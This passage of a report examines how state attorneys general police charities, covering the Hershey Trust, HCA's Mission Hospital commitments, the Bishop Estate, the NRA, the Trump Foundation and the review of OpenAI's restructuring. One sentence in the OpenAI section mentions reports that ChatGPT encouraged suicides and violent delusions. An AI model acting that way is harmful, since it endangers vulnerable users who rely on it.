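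Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. They put the trust's share of that loss at about $850 million, in line with its holding of roughly 30 percent of the stock. The advocacy group Capital Research Center later mistakenly reported the full $2.7 billion as the school's loss. Klick and Sitkoff partly blamed the election calendar, because Fisher was running for governor at the time and, they argued, supervising charities ordinarily brings an elected official little political reward. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* granted that a trustee could reasonably have favoured or opposed the sale, but called the conduct of the attorney general and the courts "outrageous".

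The reply came mostly from the town, and no academic rebuttal seems to have followed. August Memmi, a supervisor of Derry Township, where Hershey is located, told Florida Trend that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey and that the community would lose its identity if it lost the company. His objection is consistent with the arithmetic, because a share price measures what investors expect to receive and leaves out wages, local taxes and anything else the owners don't collect.

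A stronger objection comes from the court record. In 1999 the trustees told Morgan that the trust had some $750 million in accumulated income beyond its needs, and asked to spend part of it on a research institute for needy children. He refused because the institute fell outside the founders' intent. The deed also barred the trustees from using the principal to run the school. Another $850 million would therefore have done little for the pupils unless the trustees expanded the school or a court loosened the deed. Klick and Sitkoff saw these facts as part of the problem, because when they wrote, the trust was worth $8.8 billion and served only about 1,400 children. They also stressed that the trust's dependence on one company put those children at risk if the company did badly. A diversified portfolio might have grown as much with less risk, so the trust's growth from $5.5 billion does not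 refute their argument.

Their estimate is good evidence that the order was expensive for shareholders, including the charity. It cannot establish whether an attorney general should count the town's losses, a legal question that the Commonwealth Court did not decide. More generally, a wrongly granted interim order can cost a charity a great deal even if it lasts only weeks.

### Mission Hospital: the promises

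Mission Health, the nonprofit that owned the Asheville hospital, signed its first agreement with HCA on 30 August 2018 and wrote to the attorney general two days later, according to the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). North Carolina requires a charity to give 30 days' notice before it disposes of most of its property outside its normal activities, and lets the attorney general take 30 more. This review ran for four and a half months, until the office of Josh Stein, then attorney general, issued a letter of non-objection on 16 January 2019 after obtaining several changes. The sale closed on 31 January, at a price of $1.5 billion according to Sonmez's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026).

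HCA promised that for ten years it would not sell or close the hospital and would "not discontinue the provision of" a list of services there. The list included cancer care, as well as emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program", a grade that depends on standards set by the American College of Surgeons. An advisory board could release HCA from a promise, and so could events outside HCA's control that made a service impossible or commercially unreasonable. After ten years, HCA could drop a service if it no longer had the qualified staff to provide it.

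The Dogwood Health Trust, a nonprofit foundation formed as a result of the sale, has the first right to enforce these promises. If the attorney general decides that Dogwood has failed to act, he must notify it and wait 40 days before he may sue on its behalf.

The arrangement also includes an independent monitor, who reports on whether HCA is keeping its commitments. Sonmez reported that the monitor made two findings of potential noncompliance for 2025. Asheville Daily Planet's *Mission Hospital facing challenges for alleged safety violations, reduced or degraded services* described the concern as reduced and degraded emergency, cancer and other core services. Mission Health said on 24 July 2026 that it was "confident in our compliance" with the agreement.

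The monitor's findings about 2025 could not have prompted a lawsuit filed in 2023. Judge Julianna Earp never mentions the monitor in her 55-page opinion of July 2026, and she bases her account of the evidence on affidavits from nurses and doctors, HCA's internal documents, a medical expert and federal inspectors. A monitor's report can give a state early warning and a record to cite, but it does not bind HCA. If the company disagrees, Dogwood or the attorney general still has to go to court.

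### From breach to suit

Stein sued on 14 December 2023, almost five years after the sale closed but within weeks of one alleged breach and about a year of most others. Some of the emergency department's failures were older, dating from 2022. Stein alleged that HCA discontinued services during 2023, and his office was already asking HCA about its medical staff that June. A group of cancer doctors under contract to the hospital left, and then its last employed oncologist resigned. Hospital-employed oncologists saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. In November 2023, the hospital's chief executive texted a doctor that the hospital would be unable to start new patients the Monday after Thanksgiving.

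One nurse at Mission Hospital said that intensive care nurses once had no more than two patients each and now often had three. He said that in a new waiting and treatment area of the emergency department, one or two nurses could have 20 to 40 patients between them. Inspectors for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much American hospital care, have found "immediate jeopardy" to patients four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (2026). Immediate jeopardy is the agency's most serious finding.

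The federal agency lifted the January finding that same month, after accepting a correction plan. The agency could threaten the hospital's Medicare and Medicaid funding without proving a breach of contract, which gave HCA a reason to act at once.

### HCA's defence

HCA denies breaking the agreement, and most of its defence concerns what a few words mean. Both sides asked Earp to settle the main points without a trial.

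| Words in the agreement | Attorney general's reading | HCA's reading | Ruling, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not discontinue" | Keep services at least at 2019 levels | Do not eliminate a service entirely | Ambiguous; goes to trial |
| "provision" | Do whatever is necessary to deliver the service | Supply space, staff and equipment for doctors who choose to use them | For the attorney general |
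| "Oncology Services" | Covers complex blood-cancer care | Leaves it out, because negotiators dropped the word "hematology" | Unclear; goes to trial |
| "generally consistent" with the trauma programme | Enough nurses to treat patients safely | Allows occasional lapses, and the hospital kept its Level II status | Goes to trial |

The ambiguity goes back to August 2018, when Mission Health's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted a general description of the hospital's existing services and HCA insisted on a literal list. Paulus accepted the list, telling HCA's negotiator that "if we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal". Both sides now cite the same emails, the attorney general for Paulus's repeated statements that the hospital would continue as people knew it, and HCA for his acceptance of the list.

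The evidence most awkward for the state came from inside the attorney general's office. During the 2018–19 review, Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer in the office, told colleagues that Mission Health's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current services at current levels. "That's not what the APA [asset purchase agreement] says", she wrote. The office negotiated other changes but left the clause on services as it was. HCA argued that the attorney general was therefore estopped, or legally barred, from taking a position that conflicted with one HCA had relied on. Earp declined to rule for HCA on this ground because the record did not show that Harrod's superior shared her view, that anyone had passed it on to HCA, or that HCA had relied on it. A trial could still settle those points in HCA's favour.

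On staffing, HCA's witness said that intensive care had exceeded the trauma programme's ratios "less than four times a month" in 2023. Earp replied that a fact-finder could decide that missing the standard some 48 times a year was not "generally consistent" with it. She rejected the state's allegation that the hospital failed to offer ear, nose and throat surgery around the clock, finding that the state had identified no evidence for it. The department's press release said that "all claims" would go to trial. Both contract claims did survive, but one is now narrower.

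### Where the case stands

The suit has moved slowly even though both sides have all the documents. HCA's first attempt to win on the meaning of "shall not discontinue" lasted from July 2024 to April 2025 and failed. The two sides filed their larger motions in October 2025, and Earp ruled on 27 July 2026. Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, tried to join the suit to recover $3 million it said it had lost because the hospital was slow to accept ambulance patients. The court refused in July 2024, partly because adding the county would delay the case, according to WUNC's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024).

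After the July ruling, the case was due to pass to another judge, Mark A. Davis, Sonmez reported. No trial date had been set, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. In October, HCA made a new argument, that the attorney general has no power to enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, 2026, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*). A state senator, Julie Mayfield, called this "grasping at straws" in North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, was still defending his authority in court on 23 November 2026, according to Price's *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls* (2026).

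HCA's argument has an obvious weakness, since the agreement it signed expressly lets the attorney general enforce the service commitments if Dogwood does not. HCA also disputes whether the attorney general gave Dogwood the required notice, a question Earp has not yet had to decide.

### Conditions before and after closing

An attorney general has the most influence before a deal closes, because the parties want his consent or at least his silence. Fisher asked that the trustees obtain approval before selling, a condition any court could check. Stein's office accepted promises whose performance is a matter of judgement, after its own lawyer had noticed that the main one might not mean what the hospital's board thought. With four and a half months and a willing buyer, the office could have asked for minimum numbers of nurses and oncologists. HCA might have refused, as it had refused Paulus,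 but the office would then have known what it was approving. The trauma clause shows that even a loose outside standard helps, since Earp could at least compare the hospital's staffing with the surgeons' manual.

The legal basis of a condition also matters. Earp treated the attorney general's right to enforce the Mission agreement as a contractual right, not a governmental power, so she thought estoppel could in principle apply. HCA's October challenge attacks the same weakness. A state that wants to police promises from a company such as OpenAI would be safer signing the agreement itself, with its own right to sue and inspect records, than enforcing a private contract on a foundation's behalf.

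Officials can also give up conditions. In 2002 Hershey's trustees agreed separately with the attorney general's office on how they would run the trust, and a 2003 modification essentially rescinded that agreement. The school's alumni association sued to restore the original terms. A divided Commonwealth Court held that the association had a "special interest" that let it sue, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that the association's concern, though "real and commendable", did not give it standing. Unless an agreement names someone else who can enforce it, its terms last only as long as the current attorney general wants them to.

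Under the Mission Hospital agreement, HCA's ten-year promise not to discontinue services ends on 31 January 2029. After that, a shortage of qualified staff can excuse HCA from providing them. By late November 2026 the suit had been pending for almost three of those ten years, leaving a little over two for a trial, any appeal and HCA's compliance with any court order.

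## Removing insiders who misuse a charity: the Bishop Estate and the National Rifle Association

The Hershey and Mission Hospital disputes concerned deals the state knew about. An attorney general has a harder task when the people misusing a charity also run it, because they control its records, lawyers and money while the case goes on. Hawaii faced this problem in 1997 with the trustees of the Bishop Estate, which funds a school for Hawaiian children, as did New York in 2019 with Wayne LaPierre, head of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. The Hawaii trustees kept their posts for 21 months after the allegations became public, and LaPierre kept his for almost three and a half years after New York sued him.

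### How the Bishop Estate came under suspicion

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a descendant of Hawaii's first king, died in 1884 and left 378,569 acres in trust to found the Kamehameha Schools. By the late 1990s the trust was worth about $8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scandal-Beset Hawaiian Charity's Trustees Exit*. Under Bishop's will, the justices of the Hawaii Supreme Court chose its five trustees. Each received about $800,000 a year and could expect to serve for decades. Gerard Jervis, appointed in 1994, had a term running to 2018, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999). Two other trustees were Richard Wong, a former president of the state Senate, and Henry Peters, a former speaker of the House.

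Officials had signs of trouble before the public did. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began auditing the trust in 1995 or 1996. The state's probate court also appointed a lawyer, known as a master, to review each year's accounts, but the reviews ran late. In August 1997 the master, Colbert Matsumoto, was still reviewing the accounts for the two years ending in June 1995.

The court had already ordered the trustees in 1996 to adopt a written conflict-of-interest policy. One concern was a Texas methane venture in which trustees had reportedly invested more than $2 million of their own money and about $85 million of the trust's, according to the attorney general's first report on the case, which the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published in full in *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997). Trustees who invest alongside their charity have a motive to use the charity's money to prop up a failing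 venture.

The public controversy began in May 1997, when alumni and supporters of the schools marched to protest against Lokelani Lindsey, the trustee in charge of education, who had taken over much of the president's job. On 9 August, *Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997) attacked the trustees' pay, their management and the way the justices chose them. It was a newspaper essay by five prominent residents, including a federal judge and Randall Roth, who taught trust law. Three days later Governor Benjamin Cayetano told his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. By the end of the month she had found "credible allegations" that trustees had breached their duties, but she still needed sworn testimony and documents to prove them in court.

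### Subpoenas and delay

Hawaii had no statute on supervising charitable trusts, so Bronster relied on the common law and a general power to issue subpoenas. In October 1997 one of her deputies complained that the trustees were at "zero compliance", according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Bishop to Bronster* (1997). The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Judge upholds state's subpoenas* (1997) reported that Judge Kevin Chang ordered them to hand over board minutes and later that month upheld subpoenas for a staff list and a list of contractors. In November the trustees appealed to the state Supreme Court, whose justices had appointed them.

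The estate's lawyer, Bill McCorriston, argued that Bronster could investigate only violations of law and had refused to identify any, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Trustees try to block* (1997). His objection has some merit, since an attorney general who could demand every document without naming a wrong could harass any charity. But the state needed the records to find out what the trustees had done, and Chang thought an inquiry into financial misconduct and breach of duty was specific enough. In April 1998 he ruled that the estate could not appeal over the subpoenas until the investigation ended, which removed one means of delay. A lawyer for the estate called the ruling a "terrible precedent", the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1998) reported.

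Two court-appointed investigators moved faster. Matsumoto reported on 17 November 1997 that the trustees were not complying with the law or the princess's will. In December Patrick Yim, a retired judge whom the trustees had picked, called Lindsey's behaviour abusive and arbitrary. He asked the trustees to get her to resign and they refused, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tracking the trust* (2006), a timeline drawn from a book by Roth and federal judge Samuel King.

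On 10 September 1998, Bronster petitioned the court to permanently remove Peters, Wong and Lindsey, accusing trustees of taking kickbacks and mismanaging the schools (Daysog (1998), in *'Sweetheart deals' made with cronies*). She also asked the court to surcharge trustees, which means making them personally repay losses, and to temporarily remove all three and Jervis while the case continued. She did not seek to remove the fifth trustee, Oswald Stender.

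In October Judge Colleen Hirai sent the petition for permanent removal to the ordinary civil calendar, which put a hearing months away. She rejected Peters's attempt to disqualify Bronster but said she would not remove any trustee without a full trial (Daysog 1998, *Trustee ouster petition heads to civil court*). Even the trial on temporary removal did not begin until the following spring.

The Hershey judge had issued his order 23 days after the attorney general first went to court. But he only had to keep a block of shares in place, whereas Bronster was asking Hirai to remove trustees before deciding the facts. Judges are usually more cautious about that, even when delay leaves the accused in charge. Roth thought Hawaii's courts had been too cautious, and said in April 1999 that the trustees should have been removed on an interim basis a year and a half earlier.

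### The Senate rejects the attorney general

The governor nominated Bronster for a second term, but on 28 April 1999, while the temporary-removal trial was under way, the state Senate rejected her 14 to 11, against the recommendation of its Judiciary Committee. Many of her supporters saw the vote as punishment for the Bishop Estate case.

There is evidence for that view. Marshall Ige, one of the senators who voted no, was part of her investigation. Bronster alleged that the estate had paid off an $18,261 campaign debt for him through false bills. The governor asked him to abstain, although she would have lost even without his vote against her, according to Gima (1999), in *Senate ousts Bronster*. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported that three senators in the majority coalition had told the newspaper they would support her, then called themselves undecided, and then voted no. Bronster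 blamed trustees "who know how to manipulate the Legislature" (Gima (1999), in *Bronster says estate inquiry will continue*).

The senators gave other reasons. Several complained of slow legal opinions and weak support for special-education teachers. In *A senator's vote against Bronster* (Matsuura, 1999), David Matsuura, who voted no, blamed her department for inefficiency across the state government. The same three senators also voted against the governor's budget director, who was not investigating the trust, which suggests a wider quarrel with the governor played a part. Cayetano pointed to Senate leaders' fear of losing their posts and to pressure from the state's largest government workers' union. Wong denied lobbying against her, according to *Trustees deny influence on Senate* (Daysog, 1999). The known facts do not prove that the trustees arranged her defeat, but at least one senator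 had a personal reason to want her out of office.

The vote removed the attorney general who led the investigation, but the governor promised that the inquiry would continue, and the attorney general's deputies were in court nine days later. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, so a legislature there could not remove one by refusing to reconfirm them, though it could still cut the office's budget.

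### The IRS ultimatum

The IRS had sent the trust a list of tax problems on 4 January 1999. Many concerned the trustees' own conduct, so Stender and Jervis asked the court to stop all five trustees from handling the audit. In February Chang agreed, finding that the trustees' personal interests conflicted with the trust's, and appointed five outsiders to deal with the IRS.

At a meeting on 19 April, the IRS told the panel that it would not negotiate until all five trustees resigned or were removed, and that it would move to revoke the trust's tax exemption if they stayed. The trust's interim managers later estimated that losing the exemption would cost $750 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999).

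The IRS had no power to dismiss trustees (Daysog, 1999, *IRS wants trustees ousted*), so the decision fell to Chang. Wong and Peters argued that a new trustee would need at least a year to understand the organisation. Chang heard them on 7 May, three days before the panel's next meeting with the IRS, and removed four trustees the same day. He also accepted Stender's offer to resign temporarily.

In *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report*, Judge Chang (1999) held that the four trustees had breached their duty by refusing to resign or accept the IRS's conditions when the trust stood to lose its tax exemption. He did not decide whether any trustee had taken a kickback. He also found that the four had broken an agreement with the attorney general and the master, which he had made a court order in October 1998. They had promised to stop letting individual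 trustees run parts of the estate alone and to hire a chief executive under a new governance policy by 31 March 1999. They missed the deadline. On the day before the hearing, four of them voted to offer the job to an interim candidate, although the court had not approved the new system.

The order also required the trustees to surrender their offices at once, resign within ten days from any subsidiary posts they held through the trust, and stay away from its staff and records unless the interim trustees approved. A court removing an executive who diverted a lab's assets would need similar terms, because he could otherwise keep using the lab's models and giving orders to its engineers after losing his title.

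### Which pressure did most

The IRS threat was the main reason the trustees lost their positions. Bronster's petition had been before the courts for almost eight months, her temporary-removal trial was only half finished, and nobody expected the permanent case to reach trial until 2000. The trustees were out of office ten days after the panel reported the ultimatum. The threat also made Chang's decision easier, because he could find an immediate danger to the trust without first settling what the trustees had done over several years.

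| Stage | Date | Time since the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Governor orders an investigation | 12 August 1997 | 3 days |
| Judge orders the trustees to produce board minutes | October 1997 | About 2 months |
| Attorney general petitions for removal | 10 September 1998 | 13 months |
| Trustees accept a court order to change how they manage | 2 October 1998 | Almost 14 months |
| Judge takes the trustees off the tax audit | February 1999 | About 18 months |
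| Judge temporarily removes four trustees; the fifth steps aside | 7 May 1999 | Almost 21 months |
| Last trustee leaves for good | December 1999 | 28 months |

The date of the last departure comes from a cartoonist's website, Pritchett Cartoons' *What is the Bishop Estate?*, but it is consistent with the order of resignations in the newspaper's timeline.

Bronster's office helped by negotiating the order that the trustees broke, but the two dissenting trustees arguably contributed more. Their petition led to the panel that the IRS was willing to deal with. In a separate lawsuit, they persuaded Judge Bambi Weil to remove Lindsey permanently on 6 May, a day before Chang's order, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999). Hawaii's Supreme Court had recognised in 1964 that one trustee may sue another for breach of trust.

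Bronster did not regard the IRS's intervention as a success for the state. "The Internal Revenue Service's goals aren't the same as ours", she told Flanagan (1999), adding that Hawaii should have brought the estate under control itself. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reported that some critics saw the ruling as an example of the agency forcing new leadership on a charity. Peters complained of improper contacts between the IRS, Bronster and the master (Daysog 1999, *Peters says suit against IRS not ruled out*). The threat to revoke the estate's tax exemption was also poorly targeted, because the schools would have borne the cost, not the trustees. The IRS could make the same threat against the OpenAI Foundation, which is also a tax-exempt charity, but this would put little direct pressure on an executive at OpenAI Group, which is a taxable company.

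### What Hawaii recovered

The trust kept its exemption by paying the IRS $9 million plus interest and accepting five years of close federal oversight. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status* (1999) called the degree of oversight "extraordinary".

The former trustees fared better than the state's allegations would suggest. In 2000 deputy attorneys general asked Chang to surcharge them more than $200 million. He instead approved a settlement in which they admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing, and he sealed the file. An insurer for the charity was to pay $25 million, about an eighth of what the state had sought (Greene, 2000, *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii*). Separate grand juries indicted Peters in November 1998 and Wong in April 1999 for theft over an alleged kickback scheme. Both pleaded not guilty,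 and a panel of substitute Supreme Court justices threw out the indictments in 2002. The trustees lost their posts, but no court ever ruled after a trial on the most serious allegations against Peters and Wong.

The Bishop Estate scandal led Hawaii to create a permanent group of charity regulators in its Department of the Attorney General, according to the department's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017).

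### New York's case against the NRA

The NRA is based in Virginia, but New York chartered it in 1871, so New York's attorney general supervises it. In April 2019 reporters described large payments to NRA insiders and contractors, and the group's president, Oliver North, lost his post after trying to force LaPierre out. Letitia James, who had become attorney general in January, opened an investigation that April. LaPierre had run the organisation since 1991, so any misuse of its money could have gone on for years before the state investigated.

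James sued the NRA, LaPierre and three other current or former executives on 6 August 2020, about 15 months after opening the investigation. She alleged that they had misused charitable funds and contributed to losses of more than $64 million over three years. The ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant* recounts allegations that LaPierre used NRA money for trips to the Bahamas and an African safari. James also asked the court to dissolve the NRA, which shaped the next two years of the litigation.

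| Date | Event | Time since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | James opens an investigation | 15 months before |
| 6 August 2020 | James sues | 0 |
| 15 January 2021 | The NRA files for bankruptcy in Texas | 5 months |
| 11 May 2021 | The bankruptcy judge dismisses the case | 9 months |
| 2 March 2022 | The New York judge strikes out the dissolution claims | Almost 19 months |
| 5 January 2024 | LaPierre announces his resignation | 41 months |
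| 23 February 2024 | The jury finds against him | 42 months |
| 29 July 2024 | The judge bans him for ten years and refuses a monitor | Almost 48 months |
| 11 December 2024 | The judge approves the final judgment | 52 months |

The NRA was solvent when it filed for bankruptcy, and it announced that it would leave New York and reincorporate in Texas. LaPierre had not told most of the board about the filing beforehand. After a trial at which LaPierre testified, Judge Harlin Hale ruled that the NRA had not filed in good faith because it wanted to gain an unfair advantage in the New York case and escape the state's regulation. The bankruptcy attempt failed within four months, but the state had to litigate in a second court.

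The dissolution claim failed too. Judge Joel Cohen of New York's trial court found that the complaint described serious self-dealing by executives, but not public harm that would justify closing the organisation. The state could instead remove the people responsible and make them repay the money. Cohen was also concerned about the free-speech rights of the NRA's millions of members. His reasoning would make it difficult to dissolve any charity over money one executive had taken.

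After losing the dissolution claim, James still had the stronger claims against LaPierre himself, but the trial was 22 months away. LaPierre remained in charge throughout, and the board kept re-electing him. No court appears to have restricted his powers before trial. The state would have struggled to get an interim order on the spending claims alone, because a court could order LaPierre to repay travel costs later, so the harm was not irreparable.

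LaPierre announced his resignation three days before the trial opened, citing his health (Gutowski, in *NRA Beats the Monitor*). The timing suggests that the approaching trial also influenced his decision, but no judge ordered him to leave. He stayed in charge of the NRA until the resignation took effect on 31 January 2024, about four years and nine months after the investigation began and almost three and a half years after the suit was filed.

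### The verdict and the refusal of a monitor

The jury found LaPierre liable for $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1 million, so he owed nearly $4.4 million, the figure in the Washington Examiner's *Judge temporarily bars LaPierre from NRA leadership*. Jurors also found that the NRA had made false statements in its annual state filings and violated whistleblower protections. The state depends on both filings and insiders to learn of misconduct.

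Cohen decided the remaining questions himself in July 2024. James wanted a permanent ban on LaPierre and an independent monitor to report to the court on the NRA's finances for three years. LaPierre had told the court that he "would be very offended" by a ban, according to NRA Watch's *New York Attorney General Investigation* (2024), a page run by NRA critics. Cohen banned him from paid positions at the NRA for ten years, which came close to a permanent ban because LaPierre was 74.

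Cohen refused the monitor because he thought it would disrupt the NRA and cost it a good deal for little benefit, according to the Associated Press' *Judge bars former NRA CEO Wayne LaPierre from working for group* (2024). He was also wary of placing a political advocacy group under a government-backed overseer. He instead suggested changes including a compliance consultant, a reformed audit committee, a smaller board and easier access to board elections for outside candidates (Legal Newsline's *Wayne LaPierre receives 10-year ban from NRA amid ongoing legal battles* (2024)).

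The NRA presented the ruling as a victory. Its magazine, Shooting Sports USA, ran the headline *New York Attorney General Fails In Politically Motivated Attack To Dissolve NRA* (2024). The group avoided dissolution and a monitor, but the jury had found that its longtime leader misused its money.

The final judgment made the consultant mandatory. It also required the court to approve any deal to resolve the $5.4 million judgment against LaPierre. He owed the money to the NRA, so without that condition a friendly board could have forgiven the debt. Any order that makes an insider repay a charity he once controlled needs a similar safeguard.

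### The Trump Foundation

New York's case against the Donald J. Trump Foundation ended sooner, mainly because Trump already wanted to close the charity. The central misconduct took place at a televised fundraiser in Iowa in January 2016 that raised $2,823,000 for the foundation. His presidential campaign organised the event and decided who received the money. The state sued more than 28 months later, on 14 June 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Trump had offered to dissolve the foundation after the 2016 election, but then attorney general Eric Schneiderman withheld the required approval because the investigation was still open (The Conversation's *The Trump Foundation is shutting down*).

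Judge Saliann Scarpulla dismissed the state's request for an injunction but urged the two sides to settle. On 19 December 2018, six months after the suit, the foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision, which ended Trump's control of it. The dispute over money lasted until November 2019, when Scarpulla ordered Trump to pay $2 million to eight charities (*Decision + Order on Petition*, 2019). She declined to add a penalty, partly because Trump had accepted conditions on any future role in a New York charity. The foundation had only $1.78 million in liquid assets left to distribute. The NRA, by contrast, had millions of members and a leader determined to stay.

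### Retaliation against New York's attorney general

The NRA accused James of bringing her case for political reasons and to punish it for its speech. She had made that argument easier by calling the group a terrorist organisation as a candidate in 2018. Cohen dismissed the NRA's claims in June 2022, pointing to the serious misconduct James's investigation had found.

James later faced pressure from the federal government. In August 2025, the US Justice Department under Trump subpoenaed her office for records of the NRA case and of a later civil fraud suit against Trump and his company. That October, weeks after Trump had publicly urged his attorney general to act against her, a federal grand jury indicted her on mortgage-related charges. She denied the charges, and in November a judge dismissed them because the government had appointed the prosecutor unlawfully.

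The fraud suit was probably the greater grievance. The NRA case was already over, so the federal action could not change its result. But the action went further than the Hawaii Senate did with Bronster, who lost her job but was not prosecuted. An elected attorney general who sues a charity with allies in Washington now has to weigh the personal risk of prosecution along with the cost of the case.

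## The review of OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions attached, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without any state's help, whereas attorneys general in Hawaii and New York had spent years trying to remove charity leaders whose boards would not dismiss them. Altman returned five days later. In 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control over its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for more than a year and in October 2025 allowed a revised version to proceed with conditions.

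### The nonprofit's control and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to finance its research. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, whose commercial interests ranked below the mission. A profit cap limited what investors could earn, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit had also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) if OpenAI built it, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. These details come from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups that had campaigned against the restructuring.

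The board used its control of the subsidiary to fire Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit, and Reuters reported that investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not keep the company running without people who wanted him back, so they reversed their decision.

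No attorney general appears to have intervened publicly during those five days. Neither office had an obvious case, because a board may dismiss a chief executive and then reverse its decision, and no charitable asset had left OpenAI. An attorney general could still have written to remind the directors that they owed their duties to the mission and not to the investors, which might have given them a reason to hold out.

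California's inquiry came later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) dates its start to about a year and a half earlier, in roughly April 2024. It concerned the restructuring plan, and neither state seems to have brought a case over the dismissal. The consumer group Public Citizen thought the dismissal had wider importance, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

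### From the first plan to the agreements

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit. Under the plan OpenAI published on 27 December, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder, and the attorneys general would have lost most of their influence over the business.

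The nonprofit's proposed stake was worth about $30 billion, according to press reports in January 2025. That was 19 percent of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking from investors.

In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain also sent an open letter to Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

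OpenAI may also have had its own reason to give the nonprofit special voting powers. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering them to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. The attorneys general were probably the stronger influence, since the board could refuse a takeover bid by itself but could not prevent a state from asking a court to block the restructuring.

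The campaigners at Not For Private Gain objected in a letter of 12 May that the new proposal would not, by default, create any enforceable duty to put the mission first. It was also unclear whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors. Three days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

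The attorneys general also used the review to raise concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. In September 2025 they wrote jointly to the board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. Both final agreements commit OpenAI to continuing its measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

| Date | Event | Days since Delaware began |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware opens its review | 0 |
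| 6 December 2024 | California asks OpenAI for the value of its charitable assets | 58 |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan to end nonprofit control | 79 |
| 9 April 2025 | Coalition petitions California's attorney general | 182 |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control | 208 |
| 10 October 2025 | OpenAI gives California the first of two formal notices of the final transaction | 366 |
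| 27 October 2025 | California and OpenAI enter into the memorandum | 383 |
| 28 October 2025 | Delaware issues its statement of no objection, and OpenAI completes the recapitalization | 384 |

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the outcome a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That criticism is hard to accept for the review as a whole, since Delaware's review took almost three times as long as North Carolina's review of the Mission Hospital sale. It is more plausible for the last stage, since California signed 17 days after the first formal notice, but by then the two sides had been negotiating for months.

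### Control of the company and its decisions on safety

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation shares the power to remove directors with other stockholders. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

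The Foundation's ordinary shares make such a vote difficult to win. It received 26 percent of the company in October 2025, so a removal it opposed would need about 90 percent of all the other votes. This protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares to investors and the Foundation's percentage falls.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change. It may not, without that approval:

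- amend its governance guidelines
- change its mission
- sell material assets or agree to certain mergers and similar deals
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
- alter its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

All of these rights last only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. California therefore secured nonprofit control only for as long as the board wants to keep it. The directors would still owe their duties to the mission when making that decision, and an attorney general could sue them for breaching those duties.

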